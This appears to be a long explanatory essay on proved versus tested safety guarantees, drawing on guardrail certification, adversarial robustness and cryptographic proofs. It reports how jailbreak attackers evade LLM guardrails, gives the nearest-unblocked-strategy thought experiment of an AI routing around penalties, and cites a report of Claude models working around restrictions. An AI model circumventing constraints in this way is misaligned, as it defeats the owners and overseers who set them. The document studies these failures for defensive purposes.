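# What a real guarantee that an optimizer cannot circumvent a safety constraint would look like

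## What separates a constraint no one has evaded from one no one can evade?

A safety constraint on an AI system is a condition that the system's behaviour, or the effects of that behaviour, must never violate. For example, a purchasing program must stay within its budget, and a model under test must stay inside its test environment. Developers mostly check such constraints by trying to break them. If nobody succeeds, that is some evidence that the constraint holds, but a way around it may still exist. A guarantee is stronger because it is a proved statement that every strategy in a defined class respects the constraint, or violates it with at most a stated probability. Cryptographers have proved statements of this form for decades, covering attackers they have never encountered, but some of the systems they proved secure have still failed.

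An agent is any system that takes actions, and a strategy is a complete rule for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. For the purchasing program, "pay invoices when they arrive" is only part of a strategy, since a complete one also specifies what to do when an invoice is wrong or the account is empty. Even a simple agent can have too many strategies to test one by one. An agent that sees one of two signals and answers yes or no, twenty times in a row, with each answer free to depend on all the signals so far, has 2^2,097,150 possible strategies, a number with more than 600,000 digits.

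An optimizer is a system that searches possible actions for those that score best on some objective. A chess program, for example, has winning as its objective. Most of the difficulty with constraints comes from this search, because it favors actions that score well instead of sampling all possible actions evenly.

Compare, then, two claims about a constraint:

> We tried the strategies s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and none of them violated the constraint.

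> For every strategy s in the class S, s respects the constraint.

The upper claim is a record of n events. The lower one covers strategies that nobody has thought of, and a single counterexample refutes it. Unless the n strategies exhaust S, no amount of the one adds up to the other. The universal claim has a weak spot of its own, though: it holds inside S and nowhere else, so a reader has to ask what S contains. (Cryptographers fix this by writing the claim as a contest with exact rules, a security game.)

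### What a clean test record establishes

Random testing can put an upper bound on how often a constraint fails. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 cases at random and the constraint holds in all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 with n = 3,000 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. The tester can therefore claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. The bound is approximately 3/n.

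Clean results on random tests put an upper bound on how often strategies drawn the same way break the constraint, which is enough for many purposes. But if one strategy in a million breaks it, the chance that 3,000 random tests all miss that strategy is 0.999999^3000, or 99.7%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and even then it would not apply to an optimizer, which chooses strategies by score rather than at random. People rarely forbid what brings no advantage, so the strategy that breaks the constraint may well score highest, in which case its rarity offers little protection.

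Recent work on guardrails shows both the uses and the limits of such bounds. A guardrail is a filter that decides whether to block a language model's input or output. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turned general-purpose language models into guardrails by choosing their written instructions, and put an upper bound on the share of attacks each guardrail missed. They used the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934, which also handles records with some failures and reduces to the formula above when there are none. In every configuration where they could certify a set of instructions, the miss rate on fresh test data stayed at or below the target.

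Jawad and colleagues then let the attacker try again. In the ordinary test on one dataset, two sets of uncertified instructions from standard methods had missed about a third of attacks. With up to 40 attempts per attack in one case and 100 in the other, the miss rate reached 80%. Instructions certified for a 10% target missed at most 7% through 100 attempts. The researchers do not count this result as part of the guarantee, because their theorem assumes attacks drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data and does not cover an attacker who adapts.

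### A spending cap with a proof

A toy example shows what covering every strategy looks like. An agent may spend at most 100 units, and it can pay only by sending requests to a ledger, which handles them one at a time. The ledger keeps a running total T, starting at 0. When a request for an amount a ≥ 0 arrives, the ledger checks whether T + a ≤ 100. If so, it makes the payment and sets T to T + a. Otherwise it rejects the request and leaves T unchanged.

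The claim is that T never exceeds 100, whatever the agent does. The proof is by induction on the number of requests:

1. Before any request, T = 0, which is within the cap.
2. Suppose T ≤ 100 after n requests, and a further request for a arrives. If the ledger pays, it has just checked that T + a ≤ 100, so the new total is within the cap. If it rejects the request, the total is still T, which was within the cap already.
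3. So T ≤ 100 after any number of requests.

The proof holds however the agent picks its requests, whether at random or by studying every earlier reply and computing for a thousand years before asking for the next amount. It therefore covers an agent far more intelligent than any that exists, without a list of the tricks that agent might try. A tester who ran 3,000 random payment sequences against the ledger would also have found no violation, but the same test might have missed a bug planted on one rare amount.

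Now suppose the agent signs a contract to pay a supplier 500 units next month. No request reaches the ledger, so T does not change and the theorem is still true, but the owner owes 500 units. The proof limits only the sum of the payments the ledger records, not the total the agent can cost the owner, which is what the owner wanted to limit. The total can exceed that sum if the agent can incur a debt the ledger does not record or finds a second account to pay from. Rechecking the induction would not reveal either problem, because the induction is correct.

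### The nearest unblocked strategy

An agent with no interest in spending more than 100 units might never come across the contract. An optimizer whose objective needs 600 units of supplies has a reason to use it, because credit is the next best option once direct payment is blocked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), named this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes a system that rates the action X as best. Its programmers add a penalty that they believe excludes everything bad about X. The next-best action may then be X′, the action most like X that does not trigger the penalty.

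The article's example is an AI whose objective is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then considers cocaine, and after that inventing a drug that is not on the list. When the programmers forbid it to administer drugs of any kind, it plans to have a separate machine do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers add another penalty, which seems to work until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit its goals and notices that it could alter human brains directly. In the article's notation, the objective Uᵢ has an undesirable best action Xᵢ, and the programmers add a penalty Pᵢ to form Uᵢ₊₁. The new objective looks fine for the options the AI has at that moment. When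 the options expand, the best action under Uᵢ₊₁ is similar to Xᵢ, changed just enough to escape Pᵢ.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a short essay on the same problem, explains that the replacement is so similar because the forbidden behaviour probably scored highly, and a penalty on that behaviour leaves the source of the high score in place.

Arbital lists three preconditions for the pattern. First, the system must be searching for actions by their consequences, or by some other criterion that a neighbouring action can also satisfy. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is a disguised centre, but no one could do that kind of check for drugs. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they want.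 Chess is complicated too, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

All this is argument and thought experiment. The article's real-life evidence is about people, who often respond to a ban on a profitable practice by moving to the closest thing that remains legal. A commenter accepted the reasoning but doubted that it mattered much, because a design of the form "maximize this, except for the following bad cases" is so plainly unworkable that sensible developers will not build it. The reply was that the trouble arises wherever a system takes the maximum of something over a rich domain. The commenter has a point about how to write an agent's objective, but it seems weaker against constraints that developers impose from outside, because a budget, a filter or a sealed test environment rules out some options while the search continues.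 In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that in most of the cases it disclosed, its Claude models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Arbital's suggested remedy is to have an AI work within a list of approved strategies, rather than within everything conceivable minus a list of forbidden ones. The ledger is a tiny approved list, since no payment goes through it without passing the check, but the list covers only payments, so debt gets past it.

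### Nine defences and a theorem

Machine learning researchers have already publicly compared tested constraints with proved ones, in work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it wrongly. The constraint is that no alteration below a certain size may change the label. The attacker's strategies are the possible alterations, and the optimizer is a program that searches them.

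Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-evaluated nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The papers argued that all nine withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network, but proved it for none. The re-evaluation left out two defences that had proofs. Seven of the nine relied on disrupting the signal that the usual search programs follow, so the searches failed even though harmful alterations existed. With better searches, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits on the attacker that each defence's inventors had set. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh kept 55%, on the easier task of recognizing handwritten digits. Where a defence also trained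 on adversarial examples, these figures are for the defence without that training. The two defences that did not rely on disrupting the signal kept 47% and 15%.

The original evaluations were reasonably careful for their time, and several of the teams had run the strongest attacks they knew. But when an attack fails, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the defence is strong or the search was weak. Athalye and colleagues noted that an attacker needs only one way through, while "a defender must show no attack can succeed." They also listed five warning signs that a defence merely disrupts the attacker's search, but cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Other researchers treated it as a sufficient test anyway. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that it cannot settle the matter. Passing the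 checklist, like surviving the original attacks, does not prove that a defence works.

A year after the re-evaluation, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a statement of the universal kind. Randomized smoothing wraps an existing classifier in a new one. Given an image, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that the old classifier gives most often. Suppose the old classifier gives the top label with probability at least p_A under the noise, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every alteration of size less than

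R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Size here means the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, a top label that wins 99% of the time and one rival with the other 1%, R is about 1.16.

An alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original if the shift is small compared with σ. The proof finds the classifier that loses the most from this shift, out of all those that could have produced the observed p_A. For two labels, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. It still gives the top label with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − size/σ), which stays above one half as long as the alteration's size is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well, so the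 theorem holds whatever the network inside looks like and however cleverly the attacker searches. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from these probabilities alone.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, keeping the chance of a false certificate to at most 0.1%. The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 trials. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. Here, however, sampling can support a guarantee, because the defender draws the noise from the distribution that the statistics assume. The theorem then converts the result about random noise into a guarantee about alterations that an attacker chooses.

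On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in which blind guessing scores 0.1%, the smoothed classifier gave the right label with a certificate out to radius 0.5 on 49% of test images, and out to radius 3.0 on 12%. These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 lets the attacker change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. Getting the certificate also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the classifier with 49% certified accuracy labelled 67% of them correctly. The certificate does not stop an attacker inside the radius from sometimes making the classifier decline to answer.

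### Where certification stands

The figures have improved a lot since 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, first clean the noisy copies with an image-generating model and train the classifier on that model's worst mistakes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) picks the noise level separately for each image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use no noise. They build a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input, so the margin by which a label wins directly gives a safe radius, without the 0.1% chance of error. Their networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had 32 million or fewer.

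| ImageNet images with the right label and a certificate | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 (no chance of error) | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The second row rests on only 100 images, so each of its figures could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. At radius 1.0, the network without noise, whose guarantee is certain, still certifies only about a third as many images as the best smoothed network. At a much smaller radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, Hu and colleagues certify 41.2% of images.

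Even a perfect score in such a table would not show that a deployed system is secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest image with a different label, but does not establish that the present label is right. A classifier that gave every image the same label would get a certificate for every image. Benchmark figures avoid this problem because the testers know the right answers and count only certificates for correct labels. In deployment the right answers are unknown, and an image that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for its wrong label. Rotating or shifting a picture also generally falls outside the guarantee, since that changes a great many pixels at once. Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates may harm security,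 partly because users who hear the word "guaranteed" may drop their other precautions. They are clearly right about what a certificate covers, but their theorem does not establish this further claim, which depends on how people behave.

Researchers have since extended certificates to language models, measuring the radius in edits to a text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide a prompt into a fixed part and a part the attacker may edit, run the model on many copies with random parts removed, and derive a guarantee against every variant within a stated number of edits. In their tests on the Llama-3 model, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That drop is an ordinary test result, with the usual limits. The proof covers only edits within the radius, and an attacker who rewrites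 the whole request can easily exceed it.

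## How does a cryptographic proof cover every attacker at once?

A certificate for an image classifier holds only while the attacker's alteration stays within a radius. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, proved a much broader guarantee for the one-time pad, a cipher that reveals nothing about a message's contents even to an eavesdropper with unlimited time. But the one-time pad is so impractical that few people can use it. Cryptographers have found more practical ciphers by assuming a limit on the attacker's computing power and relying on an unproved belief that some problem is hard.

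### The one-time pad

The sender writes the message as a string of 0s and 1s. The key is a random string of the same length that only the sender and the receiver have. The sender compares the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, an operation cryptographers write as ⊕. For example, the message 1011 with the key 0110 gives the ciphertext 1101. The receiver combines the ciphertext with the key in the same way and gets 1011 back.

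An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can try all sixteen keys. The key 0110 gives 1011, the key 1101 gives 0000, and the full list contains every possible four-bit message exactly once. Because the sender chose the key at random, the list gives the eavesdropper no reason to favor any message over another, however fast their computer is.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published in 1949, made this exact. A cipher has perfect secrecy if, for every message M and every ciphertext E, the probability that the message is M is the same after the eavesdropper sees E as before. An eavesdropper who was already 90% sure that the message was "attack" is still 90% sure. By Bayes' rule,

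P(M given E) = P(M) · P(E given M) / P(E),

so perfect secrecy holds exactly when P(E given M) = P(E) for every M and E. In other words, every message must be equally likely to produce a given ciphertext. With an n-bit pad, exactly one of the 2ⁿ keys turns M into E, so P(E given M) is 1/2ⁿ whatever M is. That completes the proof, and at no point does it mention what the eavesdropper does with E.

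Most ciphers leak information about the message. In a Caesar cipher, the sender shifts every letter by the same amount, and the key is that amount, a number from 0 to 25. Shannon calculated what an eavesdropper learns from the encrypted form of a text that begins "creas", from the middle of the word "increases". After four letters, only two of the 26 shifts still give plausible English, "pern" with a probability of 63% and "crea" with 37%. The fifth letter rules out "pern".

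Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher the sender uses and lacks only the key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because people usually find out how a system works. He also answered the objection that the enemy at least learns that somebody sent a message, by having the sender transmit an encrypted blank whenever there is nothing to say.

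Shannon proved that every cipher with perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Any one key must turn different messages into different ciphertexts, or the receiver could not decode them, so there are at least as many ciphertexts as messages. Perfect secrecy requires that any message could have become any of these ciphertexts, and turning the same message into each one takes a different key. A company that wants to send a gigabyte of files with perfect secrecy must first deliver a gigabyte of random key by some other safe route. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or where few messages are possible. For example, if the only possible messages are yes and no, a single coin toss can choose the key.

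### What happened when the Soviet Union used pads twice

The key must also be new for each message. Encrypting two 4-bit messages with the same 4-bit key is equivalent to encrypting one 8-bit message with a key half as long as it should be. There are 256 possible pairs of messages but only 16 keys, so the two ciphertexts together rule out all but 16 pairs. An attacker who sees both ciphertexts learns exactly which bits differ between the two messages.

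During the Second World War, Soviet spies and diplomats turned their messages into numbers with a code book and then added digits from a one-time pad. *VENONA*, a short history in the US National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac, reports that the company making the KGB's pads printed about 35,000 duplicate pages under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. The Soviets sent the duplicates to users far apart to make the reuse harder to exploit.

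In October 1943 American analysts found signs that some key had been reused, and they read their first message in February 1946. Hatch (2022) notes that reuse of a key page did not guarantee that the messages could be recovered, and the analysts had to invent new statistical methods. By the time the project ended in 1980, they had read at least part of about 3,000 messages, out of many thousands. These messages helped to identify more than 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, including Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg, who had passed on atomic secrets.

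The practice was older than the war. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The two-time pad* (2018) describes a declassified account in which the British codebreaker John Tiltman recalled that the Soviets had allowed each pad to be used twice since they introduced pads in 1928. Tiltman's team could still read almost nothing. A page used twice may still be hard to break, but Shannon's theorem applies only to pages used once.

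### Limiting the attacker's computing power

Most ciphers in use today start from a short key. In a stream cipher, a public procedure G, called a generator, stretches a short random key k into a much longer string G(k), and the sender combines the message with G(k) as if it were a pad. A 128-bit key might produce a million bits of pad.

Shannon's theorem rules out perfect secrecy here, because there are 2¹²⁸ keys for 2^1,000,000 possible messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key and keep the one that gives readable text. At a billion billion keys per second, however, this would take about ten trillion years. If there is no much faster method, the cipher is safe for practical purposes, although the ciphertext contains enough information to identify the message. A guarantee for such a cipher has to limit how much the adversary can compute. (In a proof, an adversary is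 any procedure within stated limits that tries to make the system fail.)

The proof also needs a definition of failure. Defining failure as the adversary recovering the whole message turned out to be too weak, because part of a message can be enough to do harm. In the late 1970s cryptographers had built systems on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that such a function may still be easy to reverse on inputs of a special form, such as English sentences, and that it may give away part of its input. In their example, players encrypt the cards for a game over the telephone, and a player can cheat by working out a card's suit or color without identifying the exact card. Another researcher had already found that one published scheme for telephone poker leaked a bit of information about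 each hidden card.

Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, aimed for a much stronger guarantee. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), they wanted an adversary who knows the encryption method and sees the ciphertext to get no information about the message. In their 1984 paper, they wrote that whatever the adversary can efficiently work out with the ciphertext, it must also be able to work out efficiently without it. They called this a "polynomially bounded version" of Shannon's perfect secrecy, meaning that the adversary's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

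### Secrecy as a game

"No information" is hard to check directly, since there are endlessly many things an adversary might want to know about a message. Cryptographers therefore write the requirement as a security game between a challenger and an adversary. For the stream cipher it goes as follows:

1. The challenger picks a key k at random and keeps it secret.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, and gives both to the challenger.
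3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of them and returns that message combined with G(k).
4. The adversary guesses which message the challenger encrypted, and wins if the guess is right.

An adversary that guesses blindly wins half the time. An adversary's advantage is its chance of winning minus one half, so one that wins 60% of its games has an advantage of 0.10. Against a true one-time pad, every adversary has an advantage of exactly 0.

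This game covers everything an adversary might want to know about a message, because the adversary picks the messages. If the ciphertext revealed whether a message ends in 0 or 1, for example, the adversary could submit one message of each kind and win every time. So if no adversary within the limits can do noticeably better than random guessing, the ciphertext reveals nothing that such an adversary could use to tell messages apart. The messages must have the same length because the cipher does not hide length.

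### One reduction in full

The proof must still show that no efficient adversary wins this game much more than half the time. Nobody can examine every adversary, so the proof uses a reduction, which is a procedure that turns any successful adversary into a solver of a problem believed to be hard. Here, the problem is to tell the output of G from truly random bits.

Suppose, then, that some adversary A wins the game 60% of the time. Here is a test that uses A to examine a string r, which is either an output of G or truly random:

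1. Start A and let it choose its two messages, m₀ and m₁.
2. Toss a coin to pick one of them, combine it with r, and give A the result.
3. If A guesses correctly, answer "generator". If not, answer "random".

If r came from G, A is playing exactly the game described above. It wins 60% of the time, so the test outputs "generator" with probability 0.60.

If r is truly random, A has received a message encrypted with a one-time pad. By Shannon's theorem, the ciphertext carries no information about the message, so A wins exactly half the time, and the test answers "generator" with probability 0.50.

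A test that ignored r would answer "generator" equally often in both cases. The usual measure of its advantage is therefore the gap between the two rates, which here is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Over a thousand strings from G, the test would answer "generator" about 600 times, against about 500 times for a thousand random strings. (If a coin decides which kind of string it gets, the test is right 55% of the time. Some textbooks define advantage from that figure, which halves the number.)

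The same argument turns an adversary with any advantage ε against the cipher into a test with advantage ε against the generator G, and the test takes hardly longer to run than the adversary. So if no efficient test can tell G's output from random bits with an advantage above ε, no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε against the cipher. ericpony (2013), a cryptography blogger, reasons that a stream cipher with truly random bits is clearly secure, so any weakness in the real cipher must expose a difference between G and true randomness.

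The test only gives A an input and reads its answer, so A could be a short program, a huge neural network, or a method nobody has invented yet. The proof depends only on how often A wins and how long it takes. The argument holds even if A detects that r did not come from G. If A then refuses to answer, that counts as a loss, so the test answers "generator" less often on random strings, and the gap between its two rates grows.

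### How a correct reduction can protect the wrong messages

Michael Rabin had given a similar argument a few years before. In Rabin's system, the sender turns a message, written as a number m, into the remainder of m² after division by n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. Almost every such remainder has four square roots. If some method could find one of the four for a reasonable share of remainders, anyone could use it to factor n. They would pick a number i at random, square it, and give the method the remainder after division by n. All four roots produce the same remainder, so half of the roots the method finds will differ from i by more than a sign, and two such roots quickly give the factors of n. Reading messages is therefore as hard as factoring n, which mathematicians have long failed to do efficiently.

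Goldwasser and Micali found a gap in this argument. It gives the box squares of random numbers, but people send sentences, which make up a vanishing share of the numbers below n. A box that worked only on sentences could decrypt everyone's messages and still be useless for factoring, because it would return the same sentence when given a sentence's square and nothing when given a random number's square. Rabin's theorem is correct and protects random numbers, but it does not rule out this box. In the security game, the adversary may submit any two messages, including sentences, so a proof about the game covers sentences too.

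### What the guarantee rests on

The proofs for the spending cap and the one-time pad are unconditional, since they assume nothing about what is hard to compute. The proof for the stream cipher is conditional on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no efficient method solves a given problem. Here the assumption is that no efficient test can tell G's output from random bits. Cryptographers' only evidence for it is that many people have looked for such a test and nobody has found one.

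That is the kind of test record that the guarantee was supposed to replace. The reduction still relies on such a record, but for a problem that others have already studied instead of for a new cipher. This is valuable because a new cipher may have had a few months of attention from a few people, while a good hardness assumption may have had decades from thousands. When many systems rest on the same problem, every attempt to solve it tests all of them.

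Goldwasser and Micali based their own system on quadratic residuosity, the problem of deciding whether a number x is the remainder of some square after division by n, where n is the product of two unknown primes. For n = 15, for example, 4 is such a remainder and 2 is not. The problem is easy for anyone who knows the two primes, but nobody had found an efficient method without them. Their system encrypts each bit separately, as a randomly chosen x of one kind for a 1 and of the other kind for a 0. They proved that any efficient attack on the system would yield an efficient method for deciding quadratic residuosity. They had to assume that no such method exists because, as they wrote, nobody working in complexity theory had yet proved even modest lower bounds on the work needed to solve natural problems of this kind.

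The obstacle is that proving a generator secure without assumptions would also prove that P and NP differ, which is an open question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers it can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. A key for G is easy to check by running G and comparing the result. If P equalled NP, the key would also be easy to find, and every generator would fail.

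Nobody has yet resolved P versus NP. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, which follows the Clay Mathematics Institute's listing of November 23, 2026, counts it as unsolved, although a proof developed with AI has just settled another problem on the list, the Riemann hypothesis. That week Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. According to the Chinese technology news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026), Anthropic states in its paper that the paper does not resolve P versus NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the original question still needs new mathematical methods (cited in 张, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, 2026).

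Experts disagree about how far off a proof that P ≠ NP is. In June the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that none would come in his lifetime, because it would have to rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including ones that work in ways nobody can picture. A commenter correctly replied that having to rule out infinitely many algorithms is not an obstacle in itself. A short, classic proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop, and the induction for the spending cap also covers infinitely many strategies. The hard part seems to be the time limit, since mathematicians have few tools for showing that a task is possible but slow. Fortnow was also writing before the algebraic proofs appeared. After they did, the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he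 felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not make the stream cipher's guarantee unconditional. It would mean that every efficient method fails on some cases of certain problems, but a cipher needs nearly all of its random keys to be hard to find, and nobody has derived this from P ≠ NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who expects that a proof that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, since the resulting method could be too slow. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but such beliefs can be wrong. In October, Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method for certain logic puzzles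 must be.

### How long must the key be?

Goldwasser and Micali's guarantee is asymptotic, which means it describes what happens as keys grow longer. If an adversary's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length, its advantage shrinks toward zero faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length. The guarantee covers only sufficiently long keys, with no specified minimum length, so it could hold for a cipher that is worthless at every key length below a million bits.

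*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) describes a case where people misapplied an asymptotic theorem to a number of a specific size. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and outputs a few bits of each result. The theorem shows that the number of bits it can safely output per step grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length of n. Some took this to mean that nine bits per step were safe with a 768-bit n, because the base-2 logarithm of 768 is about 9.6. Koblitz and Menezes put the actual numbers into the best available proofs. One proof guaranteed security only against adversaries with a running time below a huge negative number, and the other only against adversaries limited to a tiny fraction of one step of computation. No such adversaries exist, so the proofs guaranteed nothing at that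 size.

A concrete guarantee avoids the problem by giving numbers for a particular key length: no adversary that runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε. To get such a statement from a reduction, one must keep track of how much strength the reduction loses. If an adversary takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the solver built from it takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′, Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

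(T′ · ε) / (T · ε′).

A reduction is tight if this ratio is small. For the stream cipher, the ratio is close to 1 because the test takes about as long as the adversary and has the same advantage.

Many reductions do far worse. Suppose cryptographers assume that no solver within the time limit has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against the hard problem, or about one in a trillion trillion. If the reduction loses a factor of 2⁶⁰, the proved bound for the cipher is

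2⁶⁰ × 2⁻⁸⁰ = 2⁻²⁰,

or about one in a million. An attacker who can make a million independent attempts may then succeed, as far as the proof can show. To prove a bound of 2⁻⁸⁰ for the cipher itself, its designers would need a problem on which no solver does better than 2⁻¹⁴⁰, and that generally means longer keys and slower encryption.

Losses often arise because the solver has to guess which target the adversary will attack. Suppose a system has n users and an adversary can break into one of their accounts. The solver hides its hard problem in an account chosen at random, and the adversary attacks that account with probability 1/n. With a billion users, the reduction loses a factor of about 2³⁰.

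A better proof can sometimes recover part of the loss without any change to the scheme. In the signature scheme Full Domain Hash, the signer first scrambles the message with a public function called a hash. The original proof, which treats the hash as perfectly random, loses a factor equal to the number of hashes the forger computes. The forger can compute hashes on its own machines, so that number might be 2⁶⁰. For the version of the scheme that uses the RSA function, Jean-Sébastien Coron later cut the factor to the number of signatures the forger obtains from the signer, which might be 2³⁰. If the assumed bound is 2⁻⁸⁰, the proved bound improves from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁵⁰.

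A large gap therefore does not show that a system is weak. Koblitz and Menezes note that someone may find a tighter proof, perhaps after a small change to the system or with a stronger assumption, or there may be convincing informal reasons to think that the gap does no harm. But there may also be an attack that exploits the gap. They report such attacks on several systems with many users, where breaking into some account is n times faster than the best known attack on a single chosen user. They argue that nobody should dismiss a large gap as a minor issue until someone has ruled out such an attack. They add that standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes.

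They also warn against reading too much into tightness. For one kind of encryption, a tight proof links attacks on any user to attacks on a chosen user if everyone uses the same mathematical curve, but no tight proof is known if each user picks a different one. Taken literally, this would favor a shared curve, which makes little sense because it gives attackers one target instead of many.

### The parts of a security proof

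Koblitz and Menezes divide a security proof into four parts. For the stream cipher they are:

1. **Description.** The sender draws a key k of 128 random bits, uses it for one message only, and sends the message combined with G(k). A full description also includes every check that the participants must make along the way.
2. **Definitions.** The adversary sees one ciphertext, runs for at most t steps, and wins by telling which of two messages the challenger encrypted.
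3. **Assumptions.** No test that runs for about t steps tells G's output from random bits with an advantage above ε.
4. **Proof.** The reduction turns any adversary with an advantage above ε into a test that the assumption rules out.

They add a fifth step, interpretation, in which someone tells the people who will rely on the system what the theorem guarantees. For the stream cipher, an accurate interpretation would be that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learns essentially nothing from one message except its length, provided the generator is as good as cryptographers believe. A customer who heard only "mathematically proven encryption" would not know these conditions, and might use a key twice or expect protection from an attacker who alters messages in transit, which the game does not cover.

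Since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes have argued that the word "proof" leads outsiders to expect complete certainty and discourages them from checking. They would prefer "argument". Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, rejected their first paper and defended rigorous analysis as the only approach compatible with science. The reduction for the stream cipher is a proof in the ordinary sense, as certain as the induction for the spending cap, so "argument" seems too weak for that part. But their worry about outsiders is reasonable, because someone who hears that a system is proven secure cannot tell which conditions come with the proof. They also accept that proofs are useful. A proof forces designers to be precise, and it rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on what the theorem leaves out, although attackers can read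 it and do the same.

Cable companies had been collecting the Soviet Venona messages for the US Army since 1939, but according to the Cryptologic Almanac, nobody seriously tried to read them until February 1943. American codebreakers mistakenly believed that the system was unbreakable, which is true of a one-time pad as long as nobody uses a page twice.

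## What if the attacker can do something the model leaves out?

The security game for the stream cipher gives the adversary one ciphertext and one guess. Real attackers can often do more, such as altering messages in transit, posing as one of the participants, or timing how long a computer takes to reply, and a proof about the game does not cover an attacker who does any of these. Cryptographers have responded by strengthening the adversary in their security models, which formally define what an adversary may see, do and compute, and what counts as its success. However, web encryption, Bluetooth, digital signatures and Wi-Fi all had security proofs when researchers found attacks that the models did not include.

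### From eavesdropping to decrypting on request

The weakest adversary only reads ciphertexts. The stream cipher is safe against it, provided the sender uses each key once.

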